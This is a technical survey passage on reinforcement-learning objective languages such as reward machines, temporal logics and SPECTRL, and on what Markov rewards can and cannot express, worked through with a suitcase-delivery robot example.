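If no condition holds, the machine stays where it is and outputs 0. "Failed" and "done" end the episode. The labelling function supplies the machine's input, the labels that are true after each move. One step of training then goes as follows:

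1. The agent is in environment state $s$ and machine state $u$, and takes action $a$.
2. The environment moves to $s'$.
3. The labelling function returns the true labels, for example {holding, wet}.
4. The machine moves to $u'$ and outputs the reward $r$.
5. The learner updates its entry for the pair:

$$Q(s,u,a) \leftarrow Q(s,u,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',u',a') - Q(s,u,a)\big)$$

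This is ordinary Q-learning with one extra index, $u$. The two suitcase runs now come apart at step 5:

| Step | Wet run | Dry run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | {holding}: carrying, reward 0 | {holding}: carrying, reward 0 |
| 5 | {holding, wet}: failed, reward 0 | {holding}: carrying, reward 0 |
| 9 | episode over | {delivered}: done, reward 1 |

The set of all pairs $(s,u)$ is the *product* of the environment and the automaton. Its transition probabilities come straight from the environment:

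$$p'(s',u' \mid s,u,a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' \text{ is the machine's next state for this move} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward depends on history if the state is $s$ alone, but pairing $s$ with the automaton state makes it depend only on the latest transition. Standard algorithms and their guarantees therefore apply, though the state space grows. In an example by Littman and colleagues, a grid of 25 states grows to 98. The construction is still standard, and *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) builds the same product from an LTL formula.

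An agent that can inspect the machine can also learn faster. If the coffee robot enters the office before it has any coffee, a plain learner learns only that the office is a bad place to find coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues replay each step as if it had happened in every machine state, so the robot also learns how to reach the office once it has coffee. In a simulated running task, where the agent earned 1,000 points for each lap between two marks, this method reached about nine laps per episode. A second method, which learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, reached about six. It ran at full speed to each mark and overshot, because each policy aimed only at the next mark. For the same reason, in the coffee task this method goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another one would make the whole trip shorter. The reward is correct in both tasks, and the weaker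 results come from how the method divides up the task.

The machine can also be used to generate shaping rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate how much reward is still obtainable from each machine state and use the negative of that value as the potential. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the suitcase robot gets 0.09 for each step before it has the suitcase and 0.1 for each step while carrying it. It also gets 1.0 for driving onto the wet tile with the suitcase, since that ends the episode and every final state must have the same potential. The dry run still keeps its lead of 0.43 because, as with all shaping from potentials, the discounted additions have the same total on both runs (0.9 here). In the experiments, shaping helped Q-learning on grids but not in environments with continuous states.

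### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues designed geometric LTL so that task statements would hold in any environment. One of their examples shows that a penalty can fail whatever its size. An agent chooses between two actions. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then always reaches the goal. The second reaches the goal without entering a bad state with probability $1-p$, and enters a bad state it can never leave with probability $p$. If the aim is to maximise the chance of reaching the goal without ever entering a bad state, the second action is better for any $p$ below 1.

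Now give the goal a reward of 1 and each step in a bad state a penalty of $r$, with $\gamma = 0.8$. A penalty repeated forever then costs $5r$, and the second action wins only if

$$0.8(1-p) - 5pr > 0.8 - r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r(1-5p) > 0.8p$$

At $p = 0.1$, any penalty above 0.16 works. At $p = 0.3$, the other value that Littman and colleagues consider, no penalty works, because raising it lowers the value of the right action more than that of the wrong one. By the same inequality, penalties stop working once $p$ reaches 0.2.

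Plain LTL would express the aim correctly, but an agent may be unable to learn it. Suppose one robot is certain to stay dry and another stays dry with a probability of 99.9% at each step. Over an infinite run, the first satisfies □¬wet with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, yet no fixed number of trials is always enough to tell such robots apart. Geometric LTL relaxes the requirement by letting each operator expire with a fixed probability $\mu$ at every step. (Littman and colleagues use $\mu$ this way in their construction rules, but in one example they use it for the chance of continuing.) If $\mu = 0.1$, the two robots score 1 and 0.99, and a small error in estimating the environment causes only a small error in the score.

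The suitcase task becomes

$$(\neg wet \;\mathcal{U}_\mu\; delivered) \,\wedge\, \Diamond_\mu(holding \wedge \Diamond_\mu delivered)$$

Software turns the formula into an automaton with random moves, forms its product with the environment, and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting state. Since the robot can't deliver a suitcase it hasn't fetched, the first half of the formula is enough for a comparison. With $\mu = 0.1$, expiry has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9, so the dry run scores 0.43, or 0.23 when the door is closed. The wet run scores 0 on any map.

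This independence depends on the choice of operator. "Never touch the wet floor" suggests □¬wet, and an author might well write $\Box_\mu\neg wet \wedge \Diamond_\mu delivered$. But an expired "always" counts as satisfied, and touching the wet floor after that no longer violates it. The ban has a 34% chance of expiring during the four steps before the wet tile, and the delivery deadline has a 53% chance of lasting long enough, so the wet run now scores 0.18. A dry run of nine or fifteen steps still scores higher, but one of eighteen or more scores lower, so the best behaviour depends on the map again. Lowering $\mu$ to 0.01 moves that threshold beyond 300 steps. The user therefore still has to choose a $\mu$ that suits the length of the task.

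Littman and colleagues' published demonstrations are two small grids, shown with their optimal paths. The formula requires the agent to avoid blue cells until it reaches a red one and to go on to a green one. In the second grid, the agent walks around a blue wall to reach red, then straight through the wall to reach green. The formula permits this, but someone who wrote it thinking that blue cells were always forbidden would be surprised.

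### A score for the whole run

In 2017, Li, Vasile and Belta, in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, introduced truncated LTL, the logic that Zhao and Campos later extended for Inkling. Its basic conditions are numerical comparisons instead of labels. With distances in metres, the suitcase task might read

$$\Box(d_{wet} > 0.5) \,\wedge\, \big((d_{grip} < 0.2) \;\mathcal{T}\; (d_{desk} < 0.2)\big)$$

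where $d_{wet}$ is the robot's distance from the middle of the wet patch, $d_{grip}$ the gripper's distance from the handle, and $d_{desk}$ the suitcase's distance from the desk. The operator $\mathcal{T}$, "then", requires the first condition to hold at some step before the second. The reward is the robustness of the entire run, which the agent receives at the end. "Always" takes the worst moment, "then" takes the best pair of moments, and "and" again takes the lower result. Three runs show the effect:

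| Run | Nearest to wet patch | Gripper to handle | Suitcase to desk | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry, delivered | 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| wet, delivered | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| dry, stops short | 1.3 | 0.05 | 2.0 | −1.8 |

The last two runs both violate the formula, which doesn't specify which violation is worse. The reward has to rank them anyway, and it gives 1.8 to the run with wet wheels and 0.5 to the one with the late suitcase. Many owners would rank them the other way. The ranking matters if an agent stops learning before it can satisfy the formula, but not once it has learned to do so.

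Li, Vasile and Belta tested the language on a simulated arm with three joints and on Baxter, a physical robot. In the first simulated task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles, and in the second it had to visit three goals in order among three obstacles. They compared the compiled reward with two handwritten ones, a sparse reward of fixed points and a weighted sum of distances whose weights they tuned by grid search. Over four random seeds, the tuned reward roughly matched truncated LTL on the first task but fell well behind on the second, where the arm learned nothing useful from the sparse reward. These comparisons are biased towards truncated LTL, because Li, Vasile and Belta scored all the policies by robustness, and only the truncated LTL policies were trained on it.

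The Baxter experiment has a fairer measure, which is how often the robot completed its task. The robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster without hitting the toaster or the table, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterward. It succeeded in all ten trials with the compiled reward. With a handwritten reward, whose three weights the researchers tuned, it never learned when to open the gripper. The compiled reward also needed some manual work, because the researchers had to rescale the gripper conditions to match the others. The robot quivered slightly with this reward because the specification didn't limit joint effort.

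The formula for the three-goal task contains a subtler mistake. To prevent the arm from returning to a goal, it requires that once the arm has spent a step inside a goal region, it is outside that region at every later step. Taken literally, this also forbids the arm from spending two consecutive steps in the region, which "don't revisit" would not normally rule out. Such a mistake is easy to make and hard to spot in a formula with a dozen operators.

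### SPECTRL and its task monitor

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, restrict the logic to a few constructions that resemble a small programming language. Their tool, SPECTRL, has "achieve" for a goal, "ensuring" for a constraint, a semicolon for sequence, and "or" for choice:

```
(achieve holding; achieve delivered) ensuring dry
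```

The user supplies a yes-or-no test for each predicate, along with a numerical score that is positive exactly when the test is true. The score for "near the desk" could be 1 minus the distance to the desk, and the score for "dry" could be the distance to the wet region.

The compiler builds a *task monitor*, an automaton with registers that store numbers. When the robot picks up the suitcase, one register stores the score for "holding" at that moment. A second stores the score for "delivered", and a third keeps the lowest score for "dry" so far. If the final values are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the reward is the lowest of them, 0.6. The policy decides when to count a subtask as complete, so a robot that is just close enough to the desk can finish at once with a low score or come closer for a higher one.

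Without shaping, any run that doesn't reach the final monitor state has a reward of minus infinity. SPECTRL replaces this with partial credit:

$$\text{best closeness to the next monitor state} \;+\; 2C_u(d - D) \;+\; C_\ell$$

Here $d$ is the number of monitor moves completed (along the longest path, if there are several), $D$ is the largest such number, $C_u$ is a bound on the size of the closeness score, and $C_\ell$ is a number below the reward of any finished run. Take a simplified suitcase monitor with $D = 2$, $C_u = 10$ and $C_\ell = -1$. A robot that never gets nearer than 4 metres to the suitcase has a closeness of 1 − 4 = −3 and a reward of −3 − 40 − 1 = −44. A robot that has the suitcase but stays 4 metres from the desk gets −3 − 20 − 1 = −24. A run that gets further through the task never earns a lower reward than one that gets less far.

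The rule also ranks every finished run above every unfinished one. If the robot crosses the wet tile on its way to the desk, its third register and its reward both drop to 0. That counts as a failure, but a robot that stays dry and does not arrive gets −24, which is far worse. As with truncated LTL, partial credit ranks some failures above others, though the user never stated that preference. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that their shaping preserves the ordering of finished runs.

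The SPECTRL experiments used seven navigation tasks for a simulated robot with noisy movement. Each run lasted 40 steps, and the environment contained a square obstacle. The tasks ranged from reaching one point to visiting five in order, and one added a fuel limit. The baselines were the truncated LTL reward, constrained cross-entropy (a method for learning under constraints), and SPECTRL without its second stage of shaping.

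| Tasks | SPECTRL | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| one or two targets | near 100% in all five training runs | truncated LTL similar on three of the four tasks, at least in some runs; constrained cross-entropy drops when fuel is limited |
| three targets in order | near 100% in all five | both poor |
| four or five in order | near 100% in four of five | both poor |

Jothimurugan and colleagues report a success rate of at least 97% on every task. Their learning curves leave out the best and worst of the five runs, which hides the occasional failure on the two longest tasks. They also trained a cart to move right and then back while balancing a pole. Agents trained with truncated LTL learned this too, but more slowly, and those trained with constrained cross-entropy did not learn it.

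Truncated LTL succeeded with the three-goal arm but did poorly on long sequences, probably because the policy used for the long sequences had no memory. Li, Vasile and Belta had used policies with separate parameters for each time step, so their arm could act differently in the same place at different times. In the SPECTRL comparison, the truncated LTL baseline used one neural network that received only the current state. At the point (5, 0), that network had no information about whether the robot had already been to (5, 10). SPECTRL uses a separate network for each monitor state. The experiment is therefore good evidence for pairing the environment with an automaton, but weaker evidence that one notation is better than the other.

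### Conditions that a solver can check

Recent work tries to remove the labelling function. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, use a first-order temporal logic called LTLfMT, in which arithmetic and comparisons of data stand directly in the formula. In their warehouse example the robot has to be near an object whose identifier is H123 and whose weight is below 10. The suitcase task could read

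$$G\big((x-4)^2+(y-2)^2 > 0.5^2\big) \wedge F\big(load = \text{H123} \wedge XF(\,(x-x_d)^2+(y-y_d)^2 < 0.3^2 \wedge load = \text{none})\big)$$

The software replaces each condition with a letter, which leaves the ordinary formula $G\,a \wedge F(b \wedge XF\,c)$, and translates that into an automaton. At every step, an off-the-shelf solver inserts the current readings into the original conditions and determines which letters are true. The product and the learning then work as they do for a reward machine. Olivieri and colleagues had to leave out operators that refer to a variable's next value, because a program can't always decide whether a formula containing them is satisfiable.

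Olivieri and colleagues test four methods on four parking tasks for a simulated car and three tasks for a two-jointed arm, with 20 training runs per method. All four methods start from the same compiled reward. The first is a plain learner. The second replays each move for every automaton state, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do. The third uses hindsight experience replay, which treats the place where a failed run ended as if it had been the goal. The fourth combines the two replay techniques, and only it learned the hardest parking task, in which the car must pass two checkpoints in either order and then park at the right angle. No method was consistently best on the arm tasks. Olivieri and colleagues report learning curves but no table of final success rates. Since none of the methods uses a handwritten reward, the experiments compare ways to learn from these formulas but don't test whether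 the formulas are better than a handwritten reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) make a similar change to reward machines by writing the conditions as inequalities over the raw state. They argue that a labelling function has to be general enough for all the tasks in an environment and specific enough for each one, so users have to keep extending it. In their tests, their machines produced the same results as ordinary reward machines. A variant learns the machine from experience, but it does this by matching rewards that the environment already gives, so somebody must have written a reward first. *FORM* (2025) also puts first-order formulas into reward machines but keeps the labelling function.

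*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (late 2026) derives the task definition, a dense reward, a training curriculum and diagnostics from one formal specification. This saves work and keeps the parts consistent, but the diagnostics, like Bonsai's metrics, can't reveal a requirement omitted from the specification.

### Tying words to sensor readings

Penn ASSET's *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the aim of Alur, Bastani and Jayaraman's robotics group with a specification for a kitchen robot: "Always (not spill) and Eventually (cooked pasta)". The specification is easy to read, but somebody still has to tell the robot how to recognise cooked pasta. Every specification language requires such definitions in some form.

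| Language | The user writes | The user also supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric LTL | a formula | labels and expiry probabilities |
| Truncated LTL | a formula with numerical conditions | the measured quantities, on a common scale |
| Reward machines | an automaton with rewards, or a formula to compile | a labelling function |
| SPECTRL | goals, constraints and their order | a test and a score for each predicate |
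| First-order temporal logic | a formula with arithmetic conditions | a suitable solver, and state variables that mean what the formula assumes |

Correct logic does not fix an error at this level. Suppose the floor sensor has a blind spot at the wet tile. The reward machine for the suitcase is correct, but it never receives the label *wet*, so the run across the tile ends in "done". That run again earns more than the dry one (0.53 against 0.43), so a perfect learner will always choose the wet floor. Random errors are less dangerous here, because a sensor that missed the tile by chance would have to miss it more than 81% of the time before the wet run earned more on average.

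*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining robot that has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot. The robot can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite, and it gives one worthless cell a 60% chance of containing gold. A program that rounds this to "yes" moves the machine to "has gold" after a dig there, and the error carries over to all later machine states. Keeping the probability doesn't help if the program treats every dig as independent evidence. Three digs in the same cell would then raise the belief from 0.6 to $1 - 0.4^3$, about 0.94, although the second and third digs reveal nothing new. The paper's remedy is to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history. Its agents receive correct rewards during training, so in this setting a bad detector misleads the agent about its progress but doesn't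 corrupt the reward.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) removes that protection by training the detectors on a set of labelled runs. According to the paper, nearly all deep reinforcement learning with formal languages relies on hand-designed detectors, which are hard to build for camera images. With the trained detectors, the agent calculates its own rewards. Judged by the true labels, these agents did better than agents whose reward models ignored the structure of the language. But the detectors' mistakes are now part of the compiled reward, and training can lead the agent to exploit them. *RM-VLM* (2026) goes further by turning plain-language descriptions into reward machines grounded in vision.

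Noise also affects software that learns the automaton. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, warn that detection errors lead to incorrect reward machines. Their method gives less weight to uncertain observations, and its agents performed about as well as agents with handmade reward machines. It still needs a reliable signal at the end of each episode showing whether the agent reached the goal.

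Arithmetic conditions make such definitions visible, which helps, but they don't make them right. In the parking tasks of Olivieri and colleagues, the car counts as correctly parked if

$$|x-a| + 0.2|y-b| + 0.02|\sin\theta| + 0.02|\cos\theta - 1| < 0.0144$$

where $(a,b)$ is the parking spot and $\theta$ the car's angle to the correct direction. The angle has so little weight that a car in exactly the right spot can stand 33 degrees askew and still pass. The solver evaluates this condition perfectly, and the automaton correctly records a success.

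Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge both limits of their formalism. They call the assumption of perfect event detectors unrealistic for many real problems. They also note that a designer may forget to penalise some undesirable change and an agent may find unintended ways to earn reward. "Reward machines in general do not address this problem", they write, although the machines may make behaviour that extends over time easier to specify. For example, none of the suitcase machine's four rules covers the furniture, so a robot that knocks over a lamp on the dry route still collects its full reward of 1.

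## What each kind of objective language can and cannot express

The suitcase machine ignored the lamp because nobody had written a rule about it, and adding one would have fixed that. Other preferences are harder to add because the language has no statement that matches them. An owner may then know exactly what she wants, make no mistakes in writing the specification, and still end up with an objective that ranks behaviours differently than she does.

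### Rankings as a measure of expressive power

Every objective ranks policies. A reward function ranks them by expected return, and an LTL formula ranks them by the probability that they satisfy it. The expressive power of a language in a given environment is the set of rankings that all its possible reward tables or formulas can produce.

A weaker test is whether an author can make the desired policy optimal. Ordinary rewards pass this test for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. The author can assign a reward of 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action. But an author who could write that table would already know the right action in every state and would not need a learner. The test also does not cover imperfect policies, which training often produces.

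### A task that no reward on single steps can capture

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked what an author can express with a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the latest step. They defined a task in three ways:

- *A set of acceptable policies.* Every policy in the set must be optimal and every other policy worse. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value as long as they all beat the rest.
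- *An ordering of policies*, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- *An ordering of trajectories*, meaning runs of a fixed length. It might favour runs that reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or a subgoal in under twenty.

For each definition, the paper identifies tasks that no Markov reward captures. In its main example, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. The same problem can arise for a delivery robot that shuttles forever between a storeroom and a desk, taking either a north or a south corridor, where each crossing is one action. The owner doesn't mind which corridor the robot uses, as long as it returns the same way and leaves the other corridor free for people.

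If the state records only which end the robot is at, there are four policies without randomness: NN (north out, north back), SS, NS and SN. Call the rewards for the outward crossings $n_1$ and $s_1$ and those for the return crossings $n_2$ and $s_2$. One round trip is then worth $n_1+\gamma n_2$ under NN, $s_1+\gamma s_2$ under SS, $n_1+\gamma s_2$ under NS and $s_1+\gamma n_2$ under SN. Whatever the four numbers are,

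$$V(NN)+V(SS) = V(NS)+V(SN)$$

because both sides contain the same four rewards. The two acceptable policies can't both beat the two unacceptable ones, since their sum would then have to be larger. No amount of tuning helps. Abel and colleagues give a similar case on a grid, where the agent may go in any direction but must always keep to the same one.

Under the looser definition of acceptability, a reward can express some tasks that it can't under the stricter one. If the owner only wanted the robot to use the north corridor at least once per round trip, a reward of 1 for each north crossing would rank NN, NS and SN above SS. It would also rank NN above NS and SN, a preference the owner doesn't have. A reward that made those three equal would make SS equal to them too.

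### Deciding whether a suitable reward exists

An author need not find such an equation by hand. Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that either returns a suitable reward or reports that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

1. List the *fringe*, the policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one action.
2. For each acceptable and each fringe policy, calculate how often it visits every state and takes every action there, with later visits discounted.
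3. Write each policy's return as the sum of the unknown rewards, weighted by those frequencies.
4. Require equal returns for all acceptable policies and a return lower by at least $\epsilon$ for every fringe policy.
5. Find the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\epsilon$ is above zero, return them. Otherwise, report failure.

In the corridor task, the fringe consists of NS and SN. Each must have a value at least $\epsilon$ below that of NN, so $V(NS)+V(SN)+2\epsilon \le 2V(NN)$. Since NN and SS must have equal values, the right side is $V(NN)+V(SS)$, which equals $V(NS)+V(SN)$. This implies $\epsilon \le 0$, so the algorithm reports failure.

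The requirements in step 4 are linear in the rewards, so the computation takes polynomial time. If rewards are restricted to finitely many values, the problem becomes NP-hard. In practice, step 2 is the larger obstacle because it needs the transition probabilities. The algorithm also extends to a finite list of known environments, but a task can be expressible in each of them without any single reward that works in all.

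Inexpressible tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets differ from the tasks people specify, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real author would choose a task that no reward can express.

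### Seventeen formalisms compared

A reward machine can express the corridor task because it can remember the outward corridor. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, examined how far such gains go by comparing 17 ways of stating objectives, or *formalisms*. By their definition, formalism $X$ can express formalism $Y$ if it can produce every policy ranking that $Y$ can, in every finite environment:

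$$X \succeq Y \iff Ord_X(E) \supseteq Ord_Y(E)\ \text{ for every environment } E$$

Here $Ord_X(E)$ is the set of rankings that $X$ can produce in $E$, so one ranking that $Y$ can produce in some environment and $X$ can't is enough to show that $X$ can't express $Y$. Subramani and colleagues determined whether the first formalism can express the second for all 289 ordered pairs, and drew the results as a diagram with the more expressive formalisms higher up.

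Markov rewards, LTL and *limit-average rewards*, which score a policy by its long-run average reward per step, are at the bottom of the ordering. None of them can express either of the others. Reward machines are above Markov rewards, since a machine with a single state is an ordinary reward function. Two other extensions of Markov rewards form separate branches. *Regularised* reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, and *outer nonlinear* rewards apply a function, such as a threshold, to the expected return.

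A more expressive formalism assigns any number to each whole run and averages over runs. It covers LTL, reward machines and limit averages, but it can't state that a success rate of 50% is enough and a higher one no better, because an average always rises with the success rate. Outer nonlinear rewards can state this. Among the most expressive formalisms, one assigns a number to each policy and another ranks policies by several returns at once. Each can express objectives that the other can't. The most expressive option is to list the ranking of all policies, which covers every objective by definition but saves the author no work.

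The differences near the bottom matter most for specification languages, and they have simple causes. Discounted rewards, with or without a machine, change only slightly when a policy changes slightly, whereas LTL and limit averages can change abruptly. Limit averages ignore anything that happens only once. In a deterministic environment, LTL sorts deterministic policies into two groups, those that satisfy the formula and those that violate it.

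Subramani and colleagues prove these differences one pair at a time, using a tiny environment for each. Combining their constructions gives three tasks that each suit only one of these four formalisms.

| Task | Expressible with | Why the others fail |
|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers or dumps a suitcase, then waits forever beside a wet patch. It should deliver and never touch the wet floor. | LTL | Markov rewards and reward machines can't jump when the chance of a wet step rises from zero. Limit averages ignore the single delivery. |
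| The robot makes one round trip and parks. North both ways is best, south both ways is second, and a change of corridor is worst. | Reward machines | Markov rewards fail by the corridor equation. LTL has only two grades. Limit averages ignore a single trip. |
| The robot delivers forever by fast rounds or slow ones, or enters a lift that traps it for good. It should achieve the most deliveries per hour in the long run. | Limit-average rewards | Any fixed chance of entering the lift brings the average to zero, a jump that Markov rewards and reward machines can't reproduce. LTL has only two grades. |

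(In the first task, the state during the wait must not record what happened to the suitcase, or a limit average could reward that record.)

It is debatable whether an author should want this jump, which led Littman and colleagues to let operators expire. Under □¬wet, a robot that is certain to stay dry scores 1, and a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of getting wet at each step scores 0. A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 per step until the first wet one, with a discount factor of 0.99, scores them 100 and 99.99. The formula rates the second robot the same as one that drives straight into the water, and few owners would agree.

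### Expressive power against ease of optimisation

Subramani and colleagues conclude from their diagram that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They prove the part about expressive power, but the part about optimisation is a judgement. They suspect that the formalisms at the top of the diagram are intractable in general, but they did not study their tractability.

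Some details of their proofs support the suspicion. One formalism applies an arbitrary function to the discounted return of a run, and it is as powerful as assigning any number to any run. If the rewards are chosen so that no two runs have the same return, the function can identify the whole run from that one number, but this requires infinitely precise arithmetic. Another formalism combines several expected returns and needs a separate reward function for every possible transition to reach its full power. A grid of 25 cells with four actions would need 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 reward functions.

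The comparison also covers only policies that depend on the environment's current state, which leaves out much of what specification languages do in practice. An agent with a reward machine, for example, usually sees the machine's state as well. If policies can have memory, all the proofs that one formalism cannot express everything in another still hold, but some of the positive results do not. Reward machines can then express rankings that a formalism near the top of the original diagram cannot.

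### Limits, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate studied tasks closer to everyday requests, including a group with several objectives at once. An author may want safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker, the best possible result on the worst objective, or the most speed subject to a safety limit. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. None of these three requests meets that condition except in degenerate cases.

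Suppose the suitcase robot's owner wants the fastest delivery with at most a 5% chance of wet wheels. Let the robot take the wet route with probability $p$, and let the wet tile carry a penalty $w$. With a reward of 1 for delivery and $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected return is about

$$0.43 + p\,(0.10 - 0.66\,w)$$

The best $p$ is 1 when the penalty is below about 0.15 and 0 when it is above. At the threshold, every $p$ is equally good, so no penalty makes 5% the only best choice.

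Bonsai's compiler took the minimum of the goal scores at every step and then added up these minimums. Maximizing this reward does not necessarily maximize the lowest goal total, although it seemed to. For example, a run that scores 10 and 0 on two goals at one step, and 0 and 10 at the next, totals 10 on each goal but earns a reward of 0. A run that scores 3 on both goals at both steps earns a higher reward of 6, although it totals only 6 on each goal.

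Caution is difficult to express for a similar reason. Many people would take a certain 5 points over an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a function to the points that flattens out at high values, so that 11 points count for less than 2.2 times as much as 5. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can do this across all conceivable runs if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If a second reward ranks all runs in the same order as the first, its returns can only be a rescaled and shifted version of the first's, which leaves the choice between gambles unchanged. A suitable reward may exist in a particular environment with fewer possible runs, but whoever writes the reward has to know the environment to find it.

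Their third group, *modal* tasks, concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it does it, as in "you should always be able to return to the start state". For any one environment some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, but unless the request is trivial, no single reward does so in every environment. The reward's author would have to list every state from which return is impossible. LTL doesn't help, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run, though some other temporal logics can describe what is possible. Modal requests can make behaviour more robust. An agent that trains in an imperfect simulator is safer if it avoids both dangerous states and states from which it could quickly reach them.

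These limits on what can be expressed do not make the tasks unlearnable. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for safety-first objectives, constraints, risk and some modal tasks. Most of these algorithms handle one type of objective, so changing the type may require a different algorithm.

### What the reward hypothesis requires

Defenders of ordinary rewards can reply that a language need not express every ranking, only those that make sense as goals. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences the reward hypothesis covers. They start from preferences between runs and between *lotteries*, which produce different runs with given probabilities. A Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

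- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two possible continuations multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

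The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic conditions for maximising expected utility. With the fifth, the value $u$ of a run that consists of a step $t$ followed by a continuation $h$ takes the familiar form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The discount factor $\gamma(t)$ may differ from step to step, so the theorem is more generous than the usual setup with one fixed factor.

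Several wishes from the suitcase robot's owner break these conditions:

| Wish | Condition it breaks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Return by the same corridor | Temporal γ-indifference | After going out north she prefers north for the return, and after going out south she prefers south. |
| At most a 5% chance of wet wheels, then the fastest delivery | Independence | She prefers a dry run to a 10% chance of the wet one. If each is mixed half and half with a dry run, the chances are 0% and 5%, and she prefers the faster mixture. |
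| No risk of wet wheels for any gain in speed | Continuity | No gamble between a fast dry run and a wet one is exactly as good as a slow dry run. |

Completeness fails when someone considers two values impossible to compare, which is different from being indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to the hypothesis on this ground, arguing that a reward function can encode only goals that rule out such incomparability. Switching to another of the 17 formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compare doesn't help, because all of them rank every pair of policies.

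The dispute is therefore partly about whether the conditions are reasonable. Subramani and colleagues concede that anyone who accepts continuity and independence may gain little from the upper part of their diagram. Bowling and colleagues treat policies that produce identical runs as equally good, so they also exclude preferences about what an agent would do in a state it never reaches, another of the inexpressible cases found in 2021. This exclusion seems right for judging a robot on a fixed map, but less so if the map may change. Limiting the probability of an accident breaks independence, but it is harder to dismiss as a mistake because safety rules often take that form.

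### Enlarging the state

The fifth condition differs from the others because an author can often fix a violation by adding memory to the state. In the corridor task, it is enough to add which corridor the agent used on the way out. The reward is then 1 for a return crossing through the same corridor and 0 otherwise. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) shows that a simple construction of this kind resolves the two-state example.

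*Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper by Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove, describes an algorithm that takes rewards for whole patterns of behaviour and builds an equivalent decision process with ordinary rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. This reward depends on the past only because the state doesn't record earlier requests. Reward machines and automata compiled from LTL also supply this kind of memory.

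In principle this reply goes a long way. Bowling and colleagues observe that the first four conditions are enough if the reward may depend on the entire history $h$, because the reward for a further step can simply be the change in value:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Enlarging the state makes even some cautious behaviour expressible. In one example, an agent randomly receives 0 or 1 and then chooses between 0 and 1, with a heavy penalty for variance in the total. The best choice is the opposite of what it received. An agent without memory can't do this, but one with an enlarged state can.

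A state that contains the whole history is useless for learning, though, because the agent would almost never see the same state twice, so whoever writes the objective has to decide which facts to keep. Memory alone also can't express the 5% limit, which concerns the probabilities of different runs, not the history of any single run. Nor can it fully capture whether the agent is able to return to the start, because that depends on the map, and a record of past steps doesn't fully reveal the map.

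### Writing the nearest available statement

An author who can't write exactly what she means will usually write something close to it. The corridor robot's owner might replace "the same corridor" with a reward of 1 for each north crossing. The robot then goes north both ways, which she accepts, so nothing seems wrong. But her reward is overspecified, because it specifies the north corridor when she only wanted the robot to use the same corridor both ways. If the north corridor later becomes one-way towards the desk, going south both ways would still meet her original wish, but that route earns 0 per round trip. Going out north and back south earns 1, so a retrained robot uses a different corridor each way.

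An author working in LTL has two obvious substitutes for the modal request. She can write □◇docked, but this requires the robot to keep returning to its dock, when she only wanted it to remain able to return. Returning repeatedly takes time and may rule out long jobs that would have been safe. Or she can forbid the places where she knows the robot could get stuck, for example with □¬lab for a laboratory whose door locks behind the robot. That formula leaves the robot free to work elsewhere, but it becomes underspecified if someone fits the same lock to another room.

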